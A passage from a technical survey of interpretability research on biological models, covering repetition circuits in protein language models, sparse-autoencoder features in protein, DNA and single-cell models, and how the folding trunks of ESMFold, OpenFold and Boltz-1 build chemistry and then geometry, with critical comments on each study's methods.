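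In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons in Gemma-2B were most common in two regions where its induction heads also appear. In the protein models, repetition neurons also emerged in about the same layers as the induction heads, but they often worked against the correct answer. In text models they help to produce repetitions, so finding the same kind of neuron in both domains does not establish that it has the same role.

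The biological components are more like those in text models than they appear in the table. A neuron for one amino acid resembles a text neuron for one word, and a neuron for interchangeable amino acids resembles one for synonyms. Pomerants and colleagues cite work on text models in which induction heads drive both exact copying and copying by meaning. The main difference in protein models is which tokens they treat as similar.

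The agreement with BLOSUM62 is striking because biologists have long used that table to align sequences, whereas the models were trained only to fill in missing data. However, the researchers compared each neuron with 110 overlapping BLOSUM62 groups and kept the best match. Their baseline used random sets of positions, which contain a mixture of all the amino acids. Random groups of amino acids would have been a harder test, because even an arbitrary neuron may fit one of 110 groups quite well. The choice of altered input seems to matter less, since the researchers found 73.5% of the biological neurons again when they repeated the search with shuffled segments.

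These are individual neurons, so the researchers could interpret them without a sparse autoencoder, the tool that most work on protein features has used.

### Secondary structure in ESM-3

The amino acids proline (P) and glycine (G) tend to disrupt the alpha helix, a spiral that is a common type of secondary structure (the local shapes that a protein chain folds into). ESM-3 had several important neurons that respond to these two amino acids, including one in layer 2 that distinguished them from the others almost perfectly. ESM-C had none that met the study's threshold.

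Pomerants and colleagues suggest that ESM-3 learned this from its additional training on structure and function. That is plausible, but ESM-3 also has more than twice as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The test is also limited as evidence about structure, because it counted every P and G as a "helix breaker" wherever it appeared in the protein. It shows that the neurons group these two amino acids, but not that they detect breaks in helices. A stronger test would compare the neurons' activity on P and G inside and outside helices.

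### Where the mechanism fails

The circuit analysis covered only cases that the models handled well. For identical repeats, the researchers kept sequences on which the model predicted every tested position correctly, and for approximate repeats they required more than 80% accuracy. They also required the altered input to change the prediction. The circuit therefore explains how the models succeed, but they may use other components in the excluded cases.

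A separate analysis of the failures found that ESM-3's accuracy was 45% for repeats of up to 10 amino acids with 25% to 50% substitutions, and 96% for repeats of at least 26 with the same rate of substitutions. The researchers then took identical natural repeats and gradually mutated one copy. The induction heads' contribution fell sharply once 30% to 40% of the positions differed for repeats of length 10, about 70% for length 20, and 75% to 80% for length 30. This fits the matching account, because a long repeat still has many matching neighbours after several mutations.

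Insertions and deletions pose a different problem because they shift everything on one side of the hidden position. If a head attends three positions to the right, the amino acids there will then differ between the two copies. This may explain the low accuracy, but the study did not test it. Kantroo and colleagues found that ESM2 could still use a copy with half of its positions mutated, even when the mutations included insertions and deletions. But they measured average uncertainty over whole sequences, whereas Pomerants and colleagues tested positions right next to an insertion or deletion.

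The study also left out proteins with more than two copies of a segment, and repeats that are visible only in the folded structure.

### Copying in DNA and RNA models

The evidence for DNA models is behavioural. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), Breslow, Mishra and colleagues tested Evo 2, which predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. They invented 100 rules for transforming a string of eight bits, such as reversing it or flipping every bit, and wrote the bits as DNA letters. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a rule, then tested whether it could apply the rule to a new string. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters both exceeded 40%.

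One rule was to copy the string. The largest Evo 2 DNA model did this correctly in five of eight trials (62.5%), and the text model Qwen3-14B did so in one of eight (12.5%). This result does not show that the DNA model is better at copying, because Qwen3 copies easily when the examples have a familiar layout.

Success on this task would not demonstrate induction heads either. The new string did not appear in the examples, so the model had to copy it from the question. Once the model had inferred the rule, a head that attends a fixed distance back could do the copying without searching for a match.

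Kantroo and colleagues found copying in RNA models too. Two sizes of RiNALMo, a transformer that fills in hidden letters, predicted those letters with near certainty when a random sequence appeared twice. The larger one also did so when the second segment was the reversed complement of the first. Such segments can pair up and fold the RNA into a hairpin, so they are common in real sequences. Neither model reached near certainty when the second segment was only reversed or only complemented. Ordinary induction cannot explain the hairpin result, because the model has to match positions in the opposite order and replace each letter with its partner.

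No study seems to have identified an induction head in a DNA model yet, and Breslow and colleagues leave comparing circuits to future work. Matching repeats would be harder than in proteins because DNA has only four letters. In a million random letters, a given ten-letter sequence appears by chance about once, so a model would need more than ten matching neighbours to find the right place. Evo 2 also mixes convolutional and attention layers. Since CARP can copy short repeats with convolutions alone, researchers would have to test both kinds of layer before attributing Evo 2's copying to attention heads.

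## Protein, genome and single-cell models: what sparse autoencoders recover

Pomerants and colleagues used attention heads and single neurons to explain one behaviour of protein models. Researchers who want to catalogue more generally what these models represent have mostly used sparse autoencoders. They hope to find features that people can name and features that steer the output predictably, as others have found in language models.

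The language-model results are less solid than the Golden Gate Bridge example suggests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss two large evaluations. In one, across 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the model's own activations. In the other, prompting or fine-tuning a model worked better than steering it with a feature for making it mention a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. This is often the case in biology.

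### Matching features to annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on all six layers of the 8-million-parameter version of the protein transformer ESM-2. They then compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a protein database that marks binding sites, motifs, domains and other properties on each sequence. The score was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

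Precision is the share of a feature's activating amino acids that have the annotation. Recall would normally be the share of annotated amino acids that activate the feature, but this penalises features that detect one specific spot in a long domain. For example, one feature was active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1 but its recall was 0.011, giving an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a whole domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raised this feature's F1 to 1.

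A feature matched an annotation if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model.

| | Neurons | Features | Features after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Share of that layer | 14% | 25% | 0% |
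| Different annotations matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the features' advantage, because there were 32 times as many features as neurons. The number of different annotations matched is more informative, though a larger set of features also has more chances to contain a good match. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders per layer with different settings and kept the one that best matched the annotations, so a typical autoencoder would probably have done somewhat worse.

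The strongest evidence comes from the shuffled network, whose features matched none of the biological annotations, although hundreds of them picked out single amino acids. The features that do match annotations must therefore detect something ESM-2 learned in training.

Simon and Zou demonstrated steering on a very simple case. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine recurs at every third position, and three features were active on this pattern. Simon and Zou took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they raised the three features on the glycine alone, the probability of glycine also rose at the hidden position. Raising features that simply detect glycine affected only the position where they were raised.

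This is causal evidence that some features carry information about a pattern, not just one amino acid. However, Simon and Zou chose the example because it was easy to measure. To check whether steering had produced a working binding site, they would have needed a reliable way to recognise one in a new sequence.

### Protein families and useful probes

*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses TopK autoencoders to study the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Many features were specific to one protein family. One was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases but only weakly on similar structures in other proteins. The number of family-specific features rose when the researchers enlarged the dictionary or allowed fewer features to be active at once, so that number depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

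Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the features and examined those with the largest weights. The probe for predicting whether a protein belongs in the cell nucleus relied on features that detect nuclear localisation signals, the short sequences that allow proteins to enter the nucleus. If biologists had not known about these signals, the probe would have given them a good hypothesis to test. The results for heat stability were less interesting, since that probe relied largely on how much of certain amino acids a protein contained.

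Steering was again limited. When Adams and colleagues changed the activation of a family-specific feature, the model's sequence changed least at conserved positions. This suggests that the steered model's output still satisfies the constraints on the family, but it does not show that researchers can use a feature to give a protein a chosen property.

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also found that features can be interpreted. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they used the language model Claude to compare features with what is known about each protein. The features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes.

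### An antibody feature that predicts but does not steer

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) tested prediction and steering on the same property: which of six J genes supplied the last part of the antibody's heavy-chain variable region. The most common of these genes is IGHJ4. The paper's main model, p-IgGen, has 17 million parameters and generates antibody sequences from left to right.

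A probe that used all the TopK features identified IGHJ4 with an F1 of 0.98. The best single feature in the last layer scored 0.75, compared with 0.51 for labelling every antibody as IGHJ4. But amplifying each of the three most predictive features did not consistently raise the share of IGHJ4 among 1,000 generated sequences.

A likely reason is that all three features were active inside the J region, after the model had already generated part of the segment that identifies the gene. Two responded to amino acids that all human J genes share, and the third to one found only in IGHJ4. Such features can help a probe recognise the gene without having influenced the model's choice of gene. Haque and colleagues also suggest that the autoencoder had split one general feature into several narrow ones, so that amplifying one of them was not enough.

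They had more success with an Ordered SAE, which trains a series of nested dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the activations as well as possible without the rest, which pushes them towards broad properties. The share of IGHJ4 rose as they amplified one early feature more strongly (a correlation of 0.94) and fell as they amplified another (−0.98). Sequences steered with the first feature still looked like natural antibodies on several measures. Ordered features also steered two other antibody models towards a different gene, IGHJ6.

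The steerable features were harder to interpret because they were active at scattered positions along the sequence. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the ordering, because the Ordered SAE for p-IgGen had a dictionary a quarter of the size and was trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million.

### Features and geometry in Evo 2

The DNA model Evo 2 also has a published autoencoder. One of its features responds to prophages, which are viral sequences inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested this feature on new genomes. In some it was active almost exclusively on prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a neural-network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. As with language models, the autoencoder found a meaningful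 feature without labels, but a supervised method worked better once researchers knew what to look for.

Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked on Evo 2 with its developers at the Arc Institute, also claims that the model represents evolutionary relatedness as a curved surface, with close relatives near one another along it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would probably split such a surface into many separate features, as *Structuring Sparsity* reported for the circle of curve orientations in image models.

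Related species have similar DNA, so even an untrained network might place many of them close together. The geometry is evidence about what Evo 2 learned only to the extent that it reflects relatedness better than an untrained network or simple counts of short DNA sequences would.

### An atlas of single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on measurements of gene activity (expression) in about 30 million individual cells. Their input is a list of genes from one cell, with each gene as a token. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of both models.

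| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| How the input represents expression | Rank order of genes | Numerical values |
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Length of each token's vector | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features in all layers together | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Share with a database match | 52.4% | 31.0% |

To label a feature, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes that activated it most overlapped with known gene groups, such as pathways, more than chance would predict. One feature in Geneformer's first layer, for example, grouped genes involved in copying and repairing DNA. Features also tended to be active together in modules, with themes such as metabolism and immune signalling.

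Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-labelled features from a middle layer of Geneformer, one at a time. Removing the median feature changed predictions for genes in its labelled group 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT found no difference (a ratio of 0.98), but it was a poor test because the original expression values were missing and Kendiukhov set them all to 1.

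The evidence for extreme superposition is weaker than it looks. Kendiukhov calculates that Geneformer stores more than 70 features per dimension, but this divides the total features from 18 layers by the dimensions of one. Within a layer the ratio is about 4, which is set by the dictionary size Kendiukhov chose. Another argument is that 99.8% of features did not align with any of the 50 main axes of variation in their layer, but hardly any random directions in such a large space would either.

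### Why co-expression is not regulation

Two genes are co-expressed if their activity tends to rise and fall together. One gene regulates another if changing its activity changes the other's. Suppose gene A switches on both B and C. Cells with a lot of B will usually have a lot of C, so a model can use B to predict C. But if an experimenter turns down B, nothing happens to C, because A is still switching C on.

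Training a model to predict genes from other genes in the same cell does little to teach it whether gene B affects a correlated gene C, because B helps predict C either way. Measurements of undisturbed cells may not contain enough information to determine this, whereas experiments that change one gene at a time do.

Kendiukhov tested Geneformer using experiments in which researchers had turned down individual genes in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Of 100 such changes, 92 altered at least one feature. Forty-eight of the 100 genes code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov reasoned that if the features encoded regulation, turning down a transcription factor should alter features associated with its known targets. It did so for only 3 of the 48.

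A new autoencoder, whose training data also included cells from several tissues, raised the number from 3 to 5. None of the original 3 was among the 5, which suggests noise more than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limiting factor is Geneformer, not the autoencoder.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test was not very sensitive. Each change altered only 2.5 features on average, and the database of known targets is incomplete. The test was also indirect because the model's input came from the altered cells, so a feature for the target genes could respond to their changed expression even if the model had learned nothing about what controls them.

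In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) then studied how features affect one another by removing a feature and measuring the change in later layers. This produced 96,892 links across four experiments. Some matched known biology, such as a link from DNA damage to the pause in cell division that follows it. Links between the same two biological processes appeared in both models about ten times as often as expected by chance.

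Kendiukhov then converted the links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of these predictions with the K562 experiments. The predicted direction of change was correct 56.4% of the time, against what Kendiukhov gives as a chance level of 50%. The predicted and actual effect sizes were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.038). For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets were significantly more likely than other genes to respond, but about 30 genes would show this by chance.

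Even the 56.4% may contain no information about regulation. The 50% baseline is correct only if increases and decreases are equally common among the predictions or among the real changes. If 80% of predictions and 60% of real changes were decreases, unrelated predictions would be right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). About 80% of the links in the main Geneformer experiment had the same sign. The study doesn't give the corresponding figure for the real changes, so it is hard to say what the correct baseline is.

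These links are causal inside the network, because removing one feature changes another. But they describe how the model computes its predictions, which it can do from correlations. Neither study therefore shows that autoencoders failed. The models may have learned which genes go together but little about which genes control which, and the autoencoders may have recovered this correctly.

### How much comes from the autoencoder

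The seed problem that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama probably applies to biological models too, since the training method is the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features can change from one training run to another while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. It may therefore be safer to claim that ESM-2 represents zinc-binding sites somewhere in a small group of directions than to claim that one numbered feature represents them.

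Kendiukhov's circuit study shows that how biologically coherent a circuit looks can depend heavily on the autoencoder's training data. With an autoencoder trained only on K562 cells, 52.9% of the links between labelled features joined two features that shared a biological label. With one trained on several tissues, the share was 68.8%. Geneformer and its input cells were the same in both experiments, though the second covered fewer layers. Switching the input to cells from other tissues then barely changed the share, which was 68.5%.

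Comparisons with untrained networks are more encouraging for protein models than for language models, but the two sets of results are compatible. The readable features in Heap and colleagues' random language models were tied to single tokens, and Simon and Zou's shuffled network likewise produced features for single amino acids. The shuffled network lacked features that depend on context, such as binding sites, which Simon and Zou's score tested for directly. A language-model study with a similarly demanding score might find a larger gap between trained and random networks.

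The single-cell atlas needs this control even more because each token is already a meaningful gene, so some of the structure could come from the input. Comparing the features with the main axes of variation does not rule this out, because both came from the trained network.

Checking features against existing database annotations is more objective than asking a person or a language model what a feature seems to mean, but researchers can only match features to biology that someone has already recorded. Swiss-Prot annotations covered less than 20% of ESM-2's features, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard database contained only about 350 motifs in 2025. An unmatched feature could be a discovery, an artefact or a mixture of concepts. Autoencoders were supposed to separate concepts, but Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in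 *ProtSAE* that single features in protein models often mix several.

Text has fewer ready-made labels than proteins do, but people can check a language model's feature by reading the text that activates it and the text that steering produces. Checking a protein model's feature often takes a laboratory experiment. Simon and Zou found one feature that seemed to detect a particular motif and was active on a protein with no label for it. They used another database to confirm that the protein had the motif.

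*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Proteins lost more function when a mutation weakened a labelled feature at more positions, even though the autoencoder had not been trained on those measurements. This is good evidence that the features track real properties of proteins, but it does not show that ESM-2 uses them to make its predictions.

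## Protein structure predictors: the folding trunk

Structure predictors take a protein's sequence of amino acids and output the positions of its atoms in three dimensions. In ESMFold, the protein transformer ESM-2 first turns each amino acid into a vector. The folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks, then computes how the parts of the chain lie relative to one another, and the structure module converts the result into coordinates. ESMFold can also feed its prediction back into the trunk for another pass, which is called recycling.

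Early interpretability work on ESMFold examined only the language model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, trained its autoencoders on ESM-2 and not on the trunk.

### One vector per residue and one per pair

The trunk keeps a sequence record s, with one vector of 1,024 numbers for each residue (an amino acid in the protein chain). The sequence record works much like a transformer's residual stream. The trunk also keeps a pair record z, with one vector of 128 numbers for every ordered pair of residues. A protein with 200 residues therefore has 200 sequence vectors and 40,000 pair vectors.

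A standard language model has no pair record. Its attention heads compute a score for every pair of tokens, but the model discards these scores after each layer. A lasting record is useful for folding because a protein's shape depends on the distances between pairs of residues. These distances also constrain one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. The trunk has operations called triangular updates, which revise the vector for A and C using the vectors that link each of them to B.

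Every block passes information between the two records. The pair record changes which residues attend to each other by adding a term to the attention score:

Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + β(zᵢⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key of the two residues, d is their length, and β is a learned linear map that turns a pair vector into one number per head. In the other direction, the block computes

φᵢⱼ = [uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ ; uᵢ − vⱼ]

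and uses it to update zᵢⱼ. The vectors u and v are linear maps of the residues' sequence vectors, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Before the first block, the pair record contains only information about position in the chain, so everything it holds about the amino acids has to arrive by this path.

### Patching a hairpin into a helix

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, used activation patching to find which part of the trunk determines whether a region forms a beta hairpin or two alpha helices joined by a loop. In a beta hairpin, two strands of the chain run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a short loop. The team chose 100 target proteins with each shape and sampled 10 donors with the other shape for each region they wanted to change. They replaced the target's activations in a region of 15 to 20 residues with the donor's, then used DSSP, a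 standard program for classifying local structure, to check whether the region had taken the donor's shape. They turned recycling off to simplify the analysis.

In about 10,000 trials, replacing both records in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape about 40% of the time. Patching ESM-2 or the structure module was much less effective. Putting the donor's amino acids into the input also worked less often than patching the trunk, which suggests that some patches forced a shape the full sequence would not normally produce. ESMFold assigned low confidence to the patched structures, and a method for designing sequences to fit a given structure found none that would fold into them. The experiment locates information about shape inside the model but does not predict how real proteins would behave.

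The team then patched one record at a single block, using only the roughly 4,000 cases where the full patch had worked. Sequence patches succeeded about 40% of the time at block 0 but rarely after block 7. Pair patches became effective around block 25 and peaked near block 35, at about 22% in ESMFold. If none of the excluded cases would have worked, these peaks would be about 16% and 9% of all trials.

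Pair patches also became less effective in the last blocks, partly because the standard patch replaced only the pairs inside the region. When Lu and colleagues also replaced the pairs linking the region to the rest of the protein, patches kept working in very late blocks. The standard patch probably fails there because too few blocks remain to fit the new shape into its surroundings.

### Blocking the path from sequence to pairs

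Lu and colleagues suspected that sequence patches stop working because the trunk has already copied the relevant information into the pair record. To test this, they measured how far a patch moved the pair record from the target's values towards the donor's:

α = (z_patched − z_target) · (z_donor − z_target) / ‖z_donor − z_target‖²

A value of 0 matches the target and 1 matches the donor. After a sequence patch at block 0, the pair record moved rapidly towards the donor over roughly the first ten blocks, then changed gradually. Blocking the sequence-to-pair path during blocks 0 to 10 prevented the shift.

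They also switched the path off for 15 blocks at a time. Hairpins almost disappeared when this window started in the first eight blocks, but formed as usual when it started after block 12. Switching off the opposite path, from pairs to sequence, had little effect in the early blocks, so the loss of hairpins was not just general damage from cutting a connection.

### Steering charge

Lu and colleagues next asked what chemical information passes along this path. They chose electric charge because oppositely charged residues on facing strands often help hold a hairpin together. They computed a charge direction in the sequence record from 200 helical proteins:

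v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖

The vector s̄₊ is the mean of three average vectors, one for each positively charged amino acid (lysine, arginine and histidine). The vector s̄₋ is the corresponding mean for the two negatively charged amino acids, aspartate and glutamate. This is the difference-in-means method, which researchers also use to find directions in language models.

In about 500 cases per model, the team added this direction to one helix and subtracted it from the other, at a strength of three standard deviations. The change produced hairpins in ESMFold and in two other predictors, OpenFold and Boltz-1, mainly when the team made it in early blocks.

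The controls make charge a convincing explanation. Steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge pushed them about 10 Å further apart in early blocks, while steering helices towards opposite charges drew them together. The direction could partly encode size, because positively charged amino acids tend to be larger than negative ones, but size would not easily explain why two strands steered towards negative charge also moved apart. In small proteins, the effect appeared above a threshold, grew steadily with steering strength and then levelled off.

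Still, this doesn't show that the models simulate electrostatic forces, because a network could learn from examples that oppositely charged stretches tend to form hairpins. *AlphaInterp*, an analysis of AlphaFold 3, found that accuracy collapsed without an alignment of related proteins, and concluded that the model works as a very sensitive method for recognising folds.

### Reading and steering distance

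For the late blocks, Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the distance between two residues from their pair vector:

d̂ᵢⱼ = w · zᵢⱼ + b

In all three models, the probe did poorly at block 0 but explained about 90% of the variance in late blocks. This is less surprising than the charge result. Liu, Fan and colleagues note in *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) that ESMFold is trained with auxiliary losses on the trunk's states as well as on the final structure, which could encourage a format that probes can read. However, they could also predict distance at block 24, which no output used for those losses reads directly. On their sample of proteins, a probe on the pair vectors explained 62% of the variance at block 24 and 67% at the last block, so the 90% figure may depend partly on the proteins and pairs tested.

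Lu and colleagues steered distance by moving the vectors for facing residues along the probe's direction w, towards a separation of 5.5 Å, which is typical of paired strands. Hairpins formed in all three models, most often when the team steered middle-to-late blocks. In *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026), their earlier study of that model alone, hydrogen bonds formed in around 40% of cases when they steered the best blocks. The steering strength was 20 standard deviations, which probably pushed the activations well outside their normal range.

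A simpler test supports the same interpretation. Multiplying the whole pair record by a factor between 0 and 2, just before the structure module, made the predicted protein shrink or expand. Scaling the sequence record the same way had almost no effect.

### Three models with a common ancestor

Lu and colleagues found the same two stages in all three models, despite some differences in design.

| | ESMFold | OpenFold | Boltz-1 |
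|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One sequence | Alignment of related sequences | Alignment of related sequences |
| Sequence-to-pair path | All 48 blocks | All 48 blocks | First 4 blocks only |
| Where pair patches work | Late blocks | Late blocks | Almost everywhere, peaking late |
| Effect of charge steering | Intermediate | Largest | Smallest |
| Peak success of its pair patches in ESMFold | 22% | 15% | 10% |

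The last row comes from an unusually direct test of whether different networks represent the same thing in the same way. The team ran the same proteins through two models at a time and fitted a linear map between their pair records. They rescaled each record to remove differences in variance and correlation, then restricted the map to a rotation, which is much more restrictive than ordinary regression. In the later blocks, the map from OpenFold to ESMFold explained about 90% of the variance, and the map from Boltz-1 to ESMFold explained 75%. The fit vanished when they shuffled which pairs corresponded.

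They then used this map to patch another model's pair vectors into ESMFold. OpenFold's vectors worked about two thirds as often as ESMFold's own, and Boltz-1's a little under half as often. In all six directions between the three models, substitution worked only in late blocks. Lu and colleagues call the representations functionally interchangeable, though "partly interchangeable" seems more accurate. Even partial success is stronger evidence than a similarity score, such as those used to compare image and text models, because the receiving network used the substituted vectors.

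It is much weaker evidence for universality across different kinds of network, because the models are related. OpenFold is a reimplementation of AlphaFold2, and Boltz-1 follows the design of AlphaFold 3. According to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, ESMFold uses a simplified version of AlphaFold's trunk, and its training data included around 13 million structures that AlphaFold had predicted. ESMFold also matches OpenFold, its closer relative, better than it matches Boltz-1.

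The two-stage pattern is also partly a result of the architecture. The pair record starts with no chemical information, so the sequence has to supply some before the trunk can use it to build geometry. In Boltz-1, the sequence can write to the pair record only in the first four blocks, so the architecture fixes the early timing. ESMFold and OpenFold are better evidence that the pattern is learned, because they can use the sequence-to-pair path in every block but still rely on it mostly in the early ones.

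The second stage may differ in Boltz-1 too. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* reports that information about distances within a chain comes largely from the stage that processes the alignment, while information about distances between chains develops gradually through the later blocks. This could help explain why pair patches work across almost the whole trunk. Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that no later updates from the sequence record overwrite the patch.

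Newer predictors also have compatible pair records. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) trained small non-linear networks to translate pair records between AlphaFold3, Protenix, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE, then averaged the results. With Protenix generating the final structure, the share of acceptable antibody–antigen predictions rose from 47.65% to 61.76%. The models must encode related information in forms that small networks can translate, and each must contribute something the others lack. But the four models also have similar pipelines. A better test of universality would use a predictor with no pair record, such as SimpleFold, and check whether it also handles chemistry first and geometry later.

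### What the trunk adds to the language model

Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study what ESMFold's trunk computes beyond what it receives from ESM-2. They trained TopK autoencoders on both records at five blocks, with 16 features active at a time. They trained one probe on ESM-2's final-layer vectors alone and another on the same vectors plus the trunk's features. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

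| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | +0.318 |
| A ladder of paired strand residues continues | 0.644 | 0.853 | +0.209 |
| Paired strands run in the same or opposite directions | 0.873 | 0.959 | +0.086 |
| Residue binds a metal | 0.978 | 0.992 | +0.014 |
| Residue is in a strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | +0.008 |
| Residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | +0.006 |
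| Residue binds another molecule | 0.923 | 0.924 | +0.001 |
| Residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Shuffling the trunk features across examples changed the scores by at most 0.010, so the first three gains are clearly real and most of the others are indistinguishable from zero. A ceiling effect does not explain the near-zero gains, because burial had plenty of room for improvement. The strand-direction result does not just reflect distance, which scored only 0.511 alone.

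Liu and colleagues conclude that the sequence record carries information inherited from ESM-2, while the pair record computes geometry. The contact result probably overstates how much of that geometry is new, because the probe could use ESM-2's vectors for two residues and their product, but not its attention scores. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* notes that ESM-2 developed attention patterns that correspond to three-dimensional structure. The trunk may therefore be making some existing information about pairs explicit, as well as adding more.

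The features' labels show a similar division. Among features that a language model labelled as clearly about sequence or geometry, 91% of pair features were geometric, compared with 57% of sequence features. Swapping the labelling model's questions did not remove the difference. But the supporting evidence stayed the same, and for each pair feature it already included distances, which may have encouraged geometric labels.

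*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives another reason for caution about automatic labelling. A language model asked to find the odd one out among examples that activated a feature did slightly worse than a simple rule based only on amino-acid identity (34.3% against 36.3%). But Liu and colleagues' labels do pass an independent check. Pair features labelled strand-related predicted strand pairing better than contacts within a helix, and those labelled helix-related did the reverse.

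Liu and colleagues also traced how features influence one another. Removing a sequence feature changed its linked feature in a later block 1.42 times as much as a control edit with the same size and the same alignment with the later feature's direction. For pair features, the ratio was 1.64. Against a control matched only for size, the ratios were 56.6 for sequence features and 31.7 for pair features, so using only that control would have made the circuit look far stronger.

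### Adapting the methods to pairs

Activation patching, difference-in-means directions and steering worked with essentially the same formulas as in language models. The new difficulty is choosing which record to intervene on. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the sequence record of Boltz-1 and steered along the directions they found. Steering along the helix and coil directions increased the corresponding structure. The strand direction identified strand residues well (an F1 of 0.78), but steering along it did not produce more strands at any of the 13 layers tested.

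They suggest that this is because a strand forms by pairing with another, and the pair record holds the information about that pairing. In the part of Boltz-1 that they edited, information can flow only from the pair record to the sequence record. The explanation fits Lu and colleagues' success in producing hairpins by steering distances in the pair record, although Jedryszek and colleagues did not test it directly.

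Sparse autoencoders needed more adaptation. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, argue that standard ones do not transfer cleanly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the protein's length and a concept may be spread over both records. For Boltz-2, they compressed the pair record into a summary of each residue's interactions and combined it with the sequence record. From these they learned one list of features hᵢ per residue, which reconstructs the pair vectors as

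ẑᵢⱼ = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b

where R and C are separate dictionaries for the first and second residue. This keeps the number of features manageable, and many of them matched known annotations such as disulfide bonds and active sites.

A serious limitation of the sum, however, is that replacing residue j with residue k changes the reconstruction by the same amount, C(hₖ − hⱼ), for every residue i. Suppose residue 10 touches 50 but not 90, while residue 20 touches 90 but not 50. No linear probe on these reconstructions could classify all four pairs correctly, because replacing 50 with 90 changes the reconstruction identically for residues 10 and 20. The design therefore suits properties of single residues better than the contacts that make the pair record distinctive.

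Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by applying an ordinary TopK autoencoder to each pair vector separately, but they had to rebuild the sampling and the labelling. They trained on 4.8 million pair vectors from only 967 proteins, compared with 95 million residue vectors from 500,000 proteins for the sequence record. They also wrote a new labelling prompt that described both residues and the relationship between them, since the usual list of top-activating tokens cannot describe a feature that belongs to a pair.

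## Othello-GPT: a board state inside a sequence model

Researchers who study protein or single-cell models must check features against incomplete databases. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine the exact position after every move. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on written records of chess games and found that the models' predictions suggested they were tracking the pieces. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside a similar model trained on Othello, a simpler game.

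Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 by 8 board, and the players take turns placing black and white discs. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change color, so a disc can change owner several times without anyone playing on its square again.

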